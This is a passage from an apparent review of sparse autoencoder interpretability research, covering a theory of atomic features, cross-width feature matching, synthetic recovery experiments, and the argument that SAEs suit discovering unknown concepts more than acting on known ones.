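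*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is more optimistic. It assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, only a few of which are present in any text. It proves that, under certain conditions, an SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common atomic features first, and recovers more as it grows. Two very different SAEs can therefore both be partly right.

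They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Some general features disappeared as the SAE grew and came back at the largest sizes. Chanin and colleagues saw absorption increase with width, but the public Gemma SAEs they used had at most 65,000 features. Peng and colleagues also stress that the sparsity has to be right.

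This many matches would be very unlikely if decoder directions mostly stayed near their independent random starting points. The matches are good evidence that SAEs can learn real structure, at least in these models. But embedding models don't predict a next token, so the experiment doesn't test token lists.

The theory suggests that common features are more trustworthy than rare ones, and Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on artificial data support this. They combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs recovered almost none. On real activations, however, TopK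 had no such advantage over its partly random versions.

### Acting on known concepts and finding unknown ones

If SAE features captured a model's concepts well, they should be useful in practice. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on practical tasks and announced that they were giving SAE research lower priority. Simple linear probes on the model's activations detected harmful requests better than SAE features did, including requests unlike those in the training data. The AxBench results on steering were also negative for SAE features.

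In both cases, the researchers knew which concept they wanted and had examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this is the wrong use for an SAE. Researchers with labelled examples can train a probe for exactly the right concept, which an SAE feature at best approximates. When there are no labelled examples to train a probe on, an SAE can still suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for.

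This is a reasonable defence of SAEs, and it fits token lists fairly well, since they make it quick to look through many thousands of features for something unexpected. Looking for the unexpected also makes accidental lists harder to recognise. Someone who searches for golf features can check the results against what they know about golf, which they can't do with an unfamiliar theme. Still, a few false leads do little harm if researchers test each lead properly. If a fifth of readable lists were accidental, a researcher who followed up ten of them would waste about two ablation experiments.
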